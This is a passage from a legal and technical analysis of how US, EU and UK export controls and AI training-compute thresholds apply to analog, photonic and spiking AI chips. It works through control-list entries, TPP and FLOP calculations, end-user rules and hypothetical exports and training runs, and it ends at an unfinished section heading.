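Another paragraph, 3A001.c.3, covers devices that process signals or images directly through the interaction of sound waves and light. A sound wave slightly compresses a crystal in a regular pattern, which deflects light passing through it. Engineers can use this to compare signals or separate their frequencies. The eCFR text lists convolution, the operation on which many image-recognition networks depend, and has no speed threshold. Photonic processors that hold their weights with heaters or voltages are outside c.3, but one that sets its weights with sound waves could fall within it.

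### Fast data converters

The list also controls converters themselves. Paragraph 3A001.a.5 covers converter chips that an exporter sells separately, and a.14 covers chips that combine conversion with storage or processing. ECCN 3A002.h extends similar controls to circuit boards and equipment that convert analog signals and then output, store or process the digital data. Its thresholds fall as the resolution rises:

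| Resolution of the converter | Controlled above this sample rate |
|---|---|
| 8 or 9 bits | 1.3 billion a second |
| 10 to 13 bits | 1.0 billion a second |
| 14 or 15 bits | 400 million a second |
| 16 bits or more | 180 million a second |

With 8-bit converters, a card built around the earlier 100 × 100 photonic circuit is well above the limit, and the chip itself is above the limit in a.14. The maker could avoid the card's limit by using 7-bit converters, since the table starts at 8 bits. This would make the results coarser but leave the TPP unchanged.

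Analog in-memory chips have many more converters, but each one is slow. IBM's phase-change chip performs about 8.4 million operations each time it reads all its arrays, so its peak of 63.1 TOPS corresponds to about 7.5 million readings a second, less than 1% of the limit for 12-bit converters. The 16,384 columns in its 64 cores together produce about 123 billion readings a second, but under the notes to 3A002.h, the exporter doesn't add the rates of separate channels unless the channels take turns sampling one signal.

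The maker of a fast photonic card could also argue that entry 3A002.h does not cover it, because the entry applies to items "specified to perform" the listed conversions, while an AI accelerator's specification describes matrix multiplication and may not mention converters. This argument is plausible for a sealed accelerator whose user never sees the converted signals. It is weaker if the board can also digitise outside signals, since a buyer could then use it in radar or electronic intelligence.

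An entry on the 2001 US list, since removed, also used converter performance as a criterion for controlling hybrid computers, which combine analog and digital processing. According to *Category 4*, this entry (ECCN 4A002) covered a hybrid computer if it contained a controlled digital computer, or if it had at least 32 converter channels with a resolution of 14 bits plus a sign bit and 200,000 conversions a second. A computer using IBM's chip would have easily met the channel and speed requirements, but its 12-bit converters would have fallen short on resolution.

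ECCN 4A101 still lists analog computers by name. It covers those designed or modified for use in missiles, if they are also ruggedised, radiation-hardened, or able to operate from below −45 °C to above 55 °C. An analog AI chip that operates across that temperature range doesn't meet this entry unless its maker designed or modified it for missiles.

### Composite theoretical performance and APP

Digital computers have had performance thresholds throughout this period. In 2001, the limit in ECCN 4A003 was a composite theoretical performance (CTP) of 6,500 million theoretical operations a second. The calculation started with the rate R of each computing element and adjusted it for the word length WL in bits:

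adjusted rate = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

A 64-bit element received full credit (1/3 + 64/96 = 1), and an 8-bit element received about 0.42. The metric then combined the elements, usually with a discount for every element after the first. Under TPP, by contrast, an 8-bit operation counts for an eighth as much as a 64-bit one.

In 2006, BIS replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

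APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations a second, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which works on long lists of numbers at once, or 0.3 for any other. APP is measured in weighted teraFLOPS, and the present limit in 4A003 is 70. A hypothetical server with eight ordinary processors that each perform 50 trillion 64-bit operations a second has an APP of 8 × 50 × 0.3 = 120, so it is on the list. If the same processors handled only 8-bit numbers, the APP would be zero at any speed.

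Much AI work needs only low precision, so APP misses a great deal of useful computing power. A digital AI accelerator that would have scored under CTP may score nothing under APP. This is one reason TPP, which counts operations of any bit length, suits AI chips better.

Entry 4A004, which covers optical and neural computers, had no numerical limit, and neither CTP nor APP applied to its machines. The control list defines a digital computer as one that processes data using a stored, modifiable sequence of instructions, and an optical or analog machine may have no such sequence. Governments could therefore relax the limit for digital computers as technology improved without changing the controls on the other types. An APP of 70 requires at least 78 trillion 64-bit operations a second, about 12,000 times the 2001 limit for a single 64-bit element.

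### Computers with a 3A090-level chip

The newer paragraph, 4A004.z, connects the old entry to the AI chip controls. It applies to computers that are described in 4A004 and also reach the performance parameters of ECCN 4A090, which covers computers, assemblies and components containing any integrated circuit at or above the limits of 3A090. Paragraph z.1 is for chips at the 3A090.a level, and z.2 is for chips at the 3A090.b level.

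An optical computer that fully satisfies the definition would belong in 4A004.z.1 if it used the earlier 174 × 174 photonic chip, whose TPP is 4,844, but would stay in the ordinary part of 4A004 if it used the 64 × 64 chip, whose TPP is 66. Putting a hundred of the smaller chips in one machine wouldn't change its classification, because the test is based on the performance of a single chip.

Under a note to 4A090 in the eCFR, computers include digital, hybrid and analog computers. A server maker therefore can't avoid that entry just because most of the arithmetic is analog. But the chip inside must still reach the limits of 3A090, so coverage depends on the meaning of "digital processing unit". The note's mention of analog computers gives only weak support for counting analog arithmetic, since the note may be left over from October 2022, when BIS created 4A090 and the analog clause was in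 force.

BIS says that 4A090 covers general-purpose computers, not appliances. This is consistent with its 2023 reply that it wouldn't classify a router or switch as a computer. On this approach, a server with a photonic accelerator is a computer, while a factory camera with a built-in accelerator for spotting defects is probably an appliance. The distinction doesn't affect an accelerator shipped alone.

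A similar rule, in a note to 4A003, lets a digital computer take the classification of the equipment that contains it, provided the computer is essential to the equipment and is not its principal element. 4A004 has no such note, so the maker of a camera with an optical computer inside has less explicit text to rely on than the maker of a camera with a digital one.

### Licences in the United States, the EU and the UK

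The ordinary part of 4A004 is controlled for national-security and anti-terrorism reasons. The national-security control uses "NS Column 2" of the US country chart, so exporters generally need a licence to ship to countries outside a group of close partners. The destinations that require a licence include China and can include countries to which the AI chip controls don't apply. A very slow optical computer may therefore need a licence for a country where a much faster digital machine doesn't.

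In other respects, the consequences are lighter than those of 3A090:

| | Ordinary 4A004 | 4A004.z | 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance test | None | Contains a 3A090-level chip | TPP, with density for some chips |
| National-security control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regional-stability control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exception for shipments up to $5,000 | Yes, to eligible countries | No | No |
| November 2026 data-centre control | No | Yes | Yes |

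The November 2026 rule widened this gap because it covers the .z paragraphs but not ordinary 4A004, according to Holland & Knight's list of covered items. It also ended the worldwide licence requirement that still appeared next to 4A004.z.1 in August 2026. It didn't move any item between ordinary 4A004 and .z, because BIS left the technical parameters unchanged, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes.

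The EU controls the same three types of computer, also under the number 4A004. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) implements the Wassenaar controls and those of several other international groups, and applies directly in every member state. A company needs an authorisation to send a listed item outside the EU, although a general authorisation covers most exports to the United States, Japan, the UK and a few other countries. A German start-up would need a specific authorisation to export a small optical computer to China, regardless of the computer's speed.

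The EU list can lag behind Wassenaar. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) names the December 2024 Wassenaar list as its basis, so changes that members agreed in December 2025 can only appear in a later update. The EU also has a new "500" series, described in Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, for emerging technologies that the international groups had not agreed to control. An exporter who finds no match in 4A004 should therefore check the 500 series too.

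The UK has kept the EU's numbering since leaving the EU but now updates its own list separately, so a company exporting from both London and Berlin can't assume that an entry has the same wording in both places. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) uses marks in the margin to identify items on Wassenaar's "sensitive" and "very sensitive" lists.

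## Checking end use and end user when the chip is not listed

A chip that meets none of the list's technical parameters can still need a licence because of its end use or end user. This applies to EAR99 items and to chips in the lightly controlled ECCN 3A991.p, which covers many analog and photonic accelerators. Two of the end-use and end-user controls have their own digital performance measures, on which a powerful analog or photonic system can score zero. The others depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer intends to do, regardless of how the chip computes. But nearly all these controls apply only to items under US jurisdiction, which can be hard to establish for a chip made abroad.

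### Jurisdiction over foreign-made chips

A chip made in the United States stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. If a company in Shanghai resells a US-made photonic accelerator to a laboratory in Chengdu, the resale is a "transfer (in-country)" and can need a US licence, as the original export could.

A foreign-made product is also subject to the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations such as Iran. Parts that wouldn't need a licence for the destination don't count towards that share. A German server with an unlisted US photonic chip can therefore be outside US jurisdiction when it goes to China, even if the chip is its most expensive part.

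BIS can reach further through the direct product rules. These apply to foreign-made goods that someone produced directly with certain US technology or software, or in a plant that relies on equipment derived from it. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that such goods can be subject to US law even if they contain no US parts and never enter the United States. American companies supply most chip-design software and much of the equipment in foundries, so most modern chips probably meet the technology condition. However, each rule also has a condition about the product, its destination or its recipient:

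- The advanced-computing rule covers foreign-made chips and computers that reach the parameters of 3A090 or 4A090. BIS kept its worldwide scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. It doesn't cover a foreign photonic chip below those parameters.
- The supercomputer rule covers foreign-made items that the seller knows are for a supercomputer in Macau or a country in group D:5.
- The Entity List rules apply when certain blacklisted organisations are involved. BIS marks these organisations with numbered footnotes. Footnote 1 marks Huawei and its affiliates, and footnote 4 marks Chinese organisations that BIS connects with supercomputing, including several universities. Footnote 5 matters less here because, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains, its rule covers only equipment for making chips.

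In October 2022, BIS created the advanced-computing and supercomputer rules and, as KPMG (2022) noted, expanded the Entity List rule. Jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip below the 3A090 thresholds therefore often depends on the same facts as the licence requirement, namely who will receive the chip and whether it is for a supercomputer.

### Which controls use a digital metric

| Control | Digital metric? | Items | Destinations or recipients |
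|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer rule (§ 744.23) | Yes | Not limited to 3A090; includes chips in 3A991 | Supercomputers in D:5 countries or Macau |
| Data-centre rule (§ 744.24) | Yes | 3A090 except memory, 4A090, related .z items, and their software and technology | Data centres anywhere that serve companies from D:5 countries or Macau |
| Entity List | Usually not | Those the entry specifies, often everything subject to the EAR | Named parties in any country |
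| Military end use and end users | No | For China, a set of entries that includes 3A991 | China, Russia and a few other countries |
| Military intelligence | No | Everything subject to the EAR | China, Russia and several other countries |
| Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons | No | Everything subject to the EAR | Most or all countries, depending on the weapon |
| Support by US persons | No | None required | Weapons and military-intelligence work, and advanced chipmaking in D:5 countries or Macau |
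| Letters from BIS | No | Those the letter names | Those the letter names |

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Group D:5. They include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as smaller countries such as Haiti and Eritrea.

### Supercomputers

Under § 772.1 of the EAR, a supercomputer is a computing system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet, or 400 racks that each measure 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. A petaflop is a quadrillion floating-point operations a second.

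Multiplying each limit's rate by its bit length, as in the TPP formula, gives 6.4 million for both, a little over half the threshold in the data-centre rule. The first limit is 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second (100,000 × 64), and the second is 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second (200,000 × 32).

But the supercomputer definition counts only 32- and 64-bit floating-point operations. A hypothetical cluster of photonic chips that performs 1.5 quintillion 8-bit operations a second has a combined TPP of 12 million, but if it can't do 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it scores zero petaflops. The 20 quadrillion operations a second that Intel claims for Hala Point don't count either, because they aren't 32- or 64-bit floating-point operations. The hardest case would be a large machine built from solvers like Peking University's, which reach 24-bit precision by refining rough analog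 answers. An official might treat that as equivalent to 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, whose numbers also carry 24 bits of precision, but the definition doesn't mention equivalent operations.

A non-digital chip can still need a licence if it will become part of a supercomputer. BIS requires one when the exporter knows that a covered item will help to develop, build, operate, maintain or repair a supercomputer in a D:5 country or Macau. Suppose a laboratory in China orders 100 photonic accelerators to install in a conventional machine rated at 120 petaflops at 64 bits. The accelerators add nothing to that rating, but the machine already qualifies as a supercomputer. If the accelerators are in 3A991.p, their exporter needs a licence.

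The regulations describe a supercomputer as typically having thousands of closely coupled cores that work in parallel. A data centre that rents out many separate servers fits this description less well than a single cluster with the same total computing power. The exporter therefore needs to know how many machines the customer has and how it will connect them.

### Data centres and aggregate TPP

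The data-centre rule of November 2026 applies when a data centre provides companies from D:5 countries or Macau with more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100s.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) paraphrases the definition of aggregate TPP as the sum of the TPP of the specified chips or commodities in the relevant group. BIS had already used a similar method for licence applications. Applicants must add up the TPP of each integrated circuit, according to an August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

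Because of the word "specified", a non-digital chip outside 3A090 and the related entries should add nothing to the total. In a hypothetical data centre with 20,000 of Lightmatter's photonic processors, each with a TPP of about 1,048, the chips' TPPs would add up to almost 21 million, but the aggregate TPP would be zero. If the same centre also gave a Chinese company access to H100s with a combined TPP of 10 million, its aggregate TPP would be 10 million and the rule still wouldn't apply.

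The meaning of "digital processing unit" can therefore decide the status of a whole data centre. The earlier 174 × 174 photonic chip has a TPP of 4,844 if its optical arithmetic counts, and 2,478 such chips are enough to exceed the 12 million threshold. If only its small digital part counts, the chip is outside 3A090, and a data centre could hold any number of them without reaching the threshold.

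For chips that are in scope, the rule also covers how they are used after delivery. If a data centre in Europe buys listed chips for local customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the equipment stays where it is. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculate that centres already serving such companies at a significant volume must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027. The firm also points out that BIS doesn't clearly say whether to combine the computing power of separate customers, so two unrelated Chinese companies with 7 million TPP each might or might not take a data centre over the threshold.

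BIS excludes computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the supplier files a report. Katten warn that this exclusion seems to contradict the rule's preamble, under which operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

Before November, BIS advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice, describes the new rule as a significant exception to it, and notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give the agency authority over remote access. The exception applies to listed chips, so a Chinese company that rents time on unlisted photonic accelerators in another country can still rely on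 the earlier advice, unless BIS withdraws it or the use falls under one of the controls on weapons or military intelligence.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names companies, universities, laboratories and individuals that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Each entry lists which items need a licence for that party and how BIS will review applications. Many entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items such as office supplies. The licence requirement applies when the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user.

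An exporter can therefore screen the buyer of an unusual chip without calculating the chip's performance. For example, China's National University of Defense Technology, which designed the LSMCore spiking chip, has been on the Entity List since 2015. A US company would need a licence to sell it a competing chip with a TPP of 6.

BIS can also write a narrower entry. In November 2026, it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, and six affiliates over concerns that they had diverted AI accelerators to China. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) suggests that the listing may not stop sales of less powerful chips. If so, the exporter of a photonic chip might have to work out its TPP even for a named party, which makes the entry's licence column as important as the name.

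### The suspended 50% rule

BIS traditionally did not extend a listed organisation's restrictions to legally separate subsidiaries that were not themselves listed. In September 2025, it introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the stakes of different listed parties add up, so holdings of 30% and 20% together bring a company under the rule. The rule also applies to ownership through intermediate companies. If a listed university owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of a chip laboratory, the laboratory is covered. Control without ownership, such as through board seats, does not bring a company under the rule.

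BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and estimated in the Federal Register (2025) that this would spare exporters 245 licence applications over the year. The rule was due to return after 9 November 2026, but on that day BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. National Law Review notes that this matches the extension of a trade truce between the United States and China, and that the rule's future may depend as much on diplomacy as on compliance policy.

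Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed university can generally buy an unlisted photonic chip without a licence. The exporter must still make sure the subsidiary isn't buying on the university's behalf. For listed AI chips, the suspension matters less because the headquarters controls already extend to a company's ultimate parent.

### Military and weapons uses

Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes a separate list of military end users, whose activities support military end uses. The list isn't complete, and an exporter also needs a licence to export to an unlisted company it knows is a military end user, or to make a sale it knows will support military equipment.

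For China, the military rule in § 744.21 covers a set of items that includes 3A991 chips but not EAR99 items. This is one of the few cases in which the 8 TOPS threshold in 3A991.p matters. A photonic chip rated at 10 TOPS needs a licence if it is going to a Chinese maker of military radar, while one rated at 5 TOPS may not if no other entry or control applies. In July 2024, BIS proposed extending the rule to everything subject to the EAR, so an exporter should check the current scope before relying on an EAR99 classification. BIS already requires a licence for all items going to military-intelligence organisations.

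The weapons rules are the broadest. An exporter needs a licence for any item if it knows the item will support chemical or biological weapons in any country. The nuclear rule exempts some close partners, and the missile rule depends partly on the destination and the missile's range. None of these rules sets a minimum performance, so an analog chip with a TPP of 1 needs a licence if the exporter knows it will guide a missile in a country the missile rule covers.

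BIS also limits what US citizens, permanent residents and companies may do for others. These limits can apply even if no item is subject to the EAR, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). For example, an American engineer would need a licence to install a wholly Chinese optical computer for a Chinese military-intelligence agency. The limits on chipmaking support are narrower and concern advanced manufacturing processes, so they would not normally cover helping a Chinese factory make photonic circuits on an old planar process.

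### Letters that require a licence

BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter to tell it that certain exports now need a licence. The letter can name a single product, and BIS doesn't have to amend the control list first.

Nvidia received such letters about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, before ECCN 3A090 existed. It received another in April 2025 about the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold in 3A090.b.1, and its performance density is too low to bring it under the rest of 3A090. BIS still required a licence for exports to China, and applied the same requirement to other chips matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or both.

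BIS could do the same for a photonic processor without deciding whether light passing through a mesh performs multiply-accumulates. However, BIS doesn't normally publish these letters, and each one binds only the company that receives it, so if two makers sell almost identical photonic chips, only one might need a licence. The data-centre rule has its own provision for such notices, but according to National Law Review (2026), that provision concerns the items specified in the rule.

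### A photonic accelerator for a cloud company and a university

A hypothetical American company makes a photonic accelerator with the same rating as Lightmatter's processor. If no stricter entry covers the accelerator's lasers, converters or other parts, the company classifies it as 3A991.p.

A Chinese cloud company orders 2,000 accelerators to run language models for business customers. The chips are subject to the EAR because they are American, but their classification, 3A991.p, doesn't by itself require a licence for China. The buyer's Chinese headquarters and its data centre's aggregate TPP would matter only if the chips were in 3A090 or a related entry. The exporter checks that the buyer is neither on the Entity List nor a military end user, and asks what the accelerators are for and how the buyer will connect them. If the answers raise no concerns, the sale needs no licence.

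The order has a combined TPP of about 2.1 million, equal to that of 133 H100s. The cloud company would need a licence to receive even one H100. The comparison overstates what the photonic chips could do, because slow weight loading can keep them far below their peak rate. It still shows how much hardware an exporter can send without a licence.

A year later, a university on the Entity List wants 50 of the accelerators, and its entry covers all items subject to the EAR. The American company needs a licence to sell to the university directly, and the cloud company needs one to resell 50 of its own, since the accelerators are still subject to the EAR. The American company would also have violated the rules if it had known when it shipped the original order that 50 units were for the university.

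The university might instead rent time on accelerators that stay in the cloud company's data centre. BIS's earlier advice on computing services suggests that renting alone needs no licence. That conclusion is less safe if the American company knows before shipping that the university will be the main user. BIS could then argue that the university is the end user of the accelerators, by analogy with how it treats majority remote users of listed chips.

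Now suppose a German company makes the accelerator in Europe, with American design software and factory equipment but few American parts. US law probably doesn't apply to the cloud company's order, because the chip is below the 3A090 parameters. If BIS has marked the university's entry with footnote 4, the direct product rule can bring the chip under US jurisdiction, and the sale would then need a US licence. If the entry has no footnote, the German company may be able to sell to the university without a licence, although an American company could not.

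### Temporary entries and the EU's catch-all rules

If BIS discovers a worrying technology that no entry describes, it can also place that technology in the 0Y521 series, a set of temporary entries for goods, equipment, materials, software and technology. Goods would go in 0A521, for example. These items need a licence for every country except Canada. An entry lasts for one year, and BIS can extend it while the United States tries to persuade other governments to adopt a matching control.

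In January 2020, BIS used the series for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. It defined the software by several specific features, including a graphical interface for marking objects in the images, so most image-recognition software was unaffected. The series allows BIS to act quickly, but a temporary entry for photonic processors would still need a similarly careful technical definition. If BIS described them only as chips that multiply matrices with light, it would control the smallest research device along with the largest accelerator. If it set a minimum processing rate, it would have to decide how to count optical operations.

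EU law has a closer equivalent to the American end-use rules. Under Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821, a company needs an authorisation to export an unlisted item with civil and military uses if its national authority tells it that the item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. The same applies to certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo. A company that knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. Member states can also control unlisted items under Article 9 for reasons of public security or human rights.

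If the German company learned that the university wanted its accelerator for nuclear weapons research, it would have to notify the German authorities even if no US rule applied. It is uncertain whether the regulation's clause on military uses covers China, because the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration and the regulation defines an arms embargo by reference to more formal decisions. The EU has no general counterpart to the Entity List, so the university's place on the US list wouldn't by itself require an EU authorisation.

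### How well the backstop works

End-use rules depend heavily on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence. But a Chinese buyer with a plausible commercial purpose may give the exporter no reason for suspicion. Holland & Knight explain that an exporter sending listed chips to a foreign data centre must obtain information about the centre's customer checks, and that BIS will presume knowledge if the centre refuses to provide it. An exporter of an unlisted photonic chip has general duties to respond to warning signs, but doesn't have to obtain this information.

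The Entity List depends less on what the exporter knows, because the exporter can look up the buyer's name. But BIS must first identify the organisation, and the organisation can buy through another company. BIS often acts only after a problem has come to light. Megaspeed's listing followed public allegations of diversion and doesn't recover any chips that had already reached China. Jurisdiction also limits the controls, because a foreign-made chip below the 3A090 parameters can be outside most of them.

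But end-user controls avoid the technical problems that make 3A090 hard to apply. A missile laboratory on the Entity List faces the same restrictions on an analog chip as on a digital one, and BIS doesn't need to know the chip's bit length. BIS can also respond to a product that narrowly misses the thresholds without first writing a new metric, as it did with the H20 letter. These advantages are greatest when BIS is worried about a particular buyer or product.

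End-use and end-user checks help less when the concern is the total computing power available to a country's AI industry, which is the main concern of 3A090. An ordinary cloud company can buy thousands of unlisted accelerators without being a military end user or appearing on any restricted-party list. For now, such purchases of non-digital chips would add little computing power, because most of these chips have low processing rates and it is difficult to train large models on them. If a maker solved those problems while keeping its chip outside 3A090, BIS would probably have to send that maker a letter before it could amend the list, and competitors could keep selling similar chips until the amendment.

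## Counting non-digital operations toward AI training thresholds

Export controls apply mainly to chips, but some newer laws in the EU, California and New York apply to AI models and use the amount of arithmetic in a model's training to decide whether its developer has special duties. These laws count total operations, not operations per second, and don't multiply by bit length, which is the hardest part of calculating TPP for non-digital chips. But they refer to "floating-point" or "integer" operations, and it isn't clear whether analog computations done with electric current or light count as either.

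### The wording of the thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack. The Act presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities behind this risk if the computation used to train it, "measured in floating point operations", exceeds 10²⁵. Article 3 defines a floating-point operation (FLOP) as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Computers typically store these numbers as a fixed-length integer and an exponent, as if 6.5 were written in decimal as 65 × 10⁻¹.

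The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission first proposed 10²² and raised it after a public consultation.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier model", a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The model's developer must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

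New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ "computational operations" and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with California's definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the final text's threshold as the same "integer or floating-point" one that California uses. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

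The US export rules also had a training threshold for a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created ECCN 4E091, with a threshold of 10²⁶ "operations", for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers kept them private. This AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced, and the entry would be among the "other regulatory changes" that the Bureau rescinded in November 2026.

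| Law | Threshold | What it counts | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Floating-point operations | Suggests a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Floating-point operations | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point operations | Frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point operations | Frontier model, from 2027 |
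| Former ECCN 4E091 | 10²⁶ | Operations | Export licence for unpublished weights |

These definitions may change again. The EU amended Article 3 in 2026, and the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page has new definitions of small and mid-sized companies. Providers should therefore check the current text of point 67, which defines a floating-point operation. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027. New York's annual reports, which can recommend changes to the law, begin in 2028.

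### Counting from the model

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and performs about one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, for each parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about two more multiply-accumulates per parameter. One passes the error back to the previous layer, and the other calculates how much to change the weight. The total is six operations per parameter for each token:

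C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) gives this approximation for large dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token. In one of its examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The formula has no term for the chip, so two companies that train the same model on the same data with the same algorithm get the same result whether the multiplications happen in logic gates or in an analog array.

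### Counting from the hardware

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. In the Commission's example, an image model took 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10²³ FLOP.

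This method works well for digital accelerators because their makers publish H. An analog or photonic chip may have a TOPS figure but no rate in FLOP, and a single chip can have several peak rates. IBM's phase-change chip, for example, reaches 63.1 TOPS in its fast mode and 16.1 in its precise one. If a developer trained a model on similar chips in the precise mode and kept them busy half the time, they would average about 8 TOPS each, but multiplying the fast-mode peak by 50% would give about 32. The developer has to measure utilisation as a fraction of the same peak it uses for H, not as the fraction of time the chips are busy.

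The uncertainty is larger for spiking hardware. Suppose Intel's Hala Point could train a network for 100 days at full speed. At its rate of 380 trillion synaptic operations a second, counting each as two operations, the total would be about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations. At the advertised rate of 20 quadrillion operations a second, which apparently includes work that the system skips, the total would be 1.7 × 10²³. Only the larger total exceeds the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model.

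The smaller figure is the better estimate because training compute counts the operations performed, so a model developer can leave out operations that never took place. An exporter calculating TPP has to assume that every neuron fires, because TPP measures a chip's peak performance.

The Commission lets providers use any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. That margin is far too small to cover a disagreement over what counts as an operation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the limits of both methods and the need to standardise them.

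### A model trained mostly in analog arrays

Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) would take 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU threshold. This would take 6,000 Nvidia H100s about 94 days, at the 989 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes.

An analog array can in principle do all three multiply-accumulates. For the forward pass, the chip applies voltages to the rows and reads the currents from the columns. To pass errors back, it applies them as voltages to the columns and reads the currents from the rows. It can change the weights by sending pulses along the rows and columns together, so that each cell's conductance changes in proportion to the product of its two signals. A design could also leave some of this work to digital circuits.

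The table shows how much of the total would remain if analog operations did not count.

| Work done in analog arrays | Analog operations | Digital operations | Digital total compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Forward pass and passing errors back | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| 95% of all operations | 2.28 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Below |

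With 95% of the operations in analog arrays, only 1.2 × 10²⁴ digital operations remain, about an eighth of the EU threshold. Moving just over 58% of the operations to analog arrays is enough to bring the digital total below the threshold.

The model is too small for the laws in California and New York to apply, however its developer counts operations. Training a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a fifth more than the threshold in both laws. If analog operations didn't count, moving slightly more than a sixth of the work to analog arrays would exempt this larger model from both laws.

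### The case for leaving analog operations out

The argument for excluding non-digital operations rests mainly on the definitions. The EU's definition covers only operations involving floating-point numbers, which have a fixed precision and an exponent. A current or the brightness of a beam has no exponent and can take any value within a range. On this view, the only floating-point operations are those in the digital circuits around the array.

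The drafting of the US laws gives some support to a strict reading. California's legislature specified integer and floating-point operations, whereas BIS wrote only "operations" in 4E091. New York first used the broader "computational operations" but later dropped that wording. A lawyer might conclude that only the two named types now count. However, New York made the change as part of a general alignment with California, so it is weak evidence of a decision about analog hardware.

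Developers would also benefit from a rule they can apply before training starts, because breaking these laws can be expensive. EU fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and California's penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

### The case for counting them

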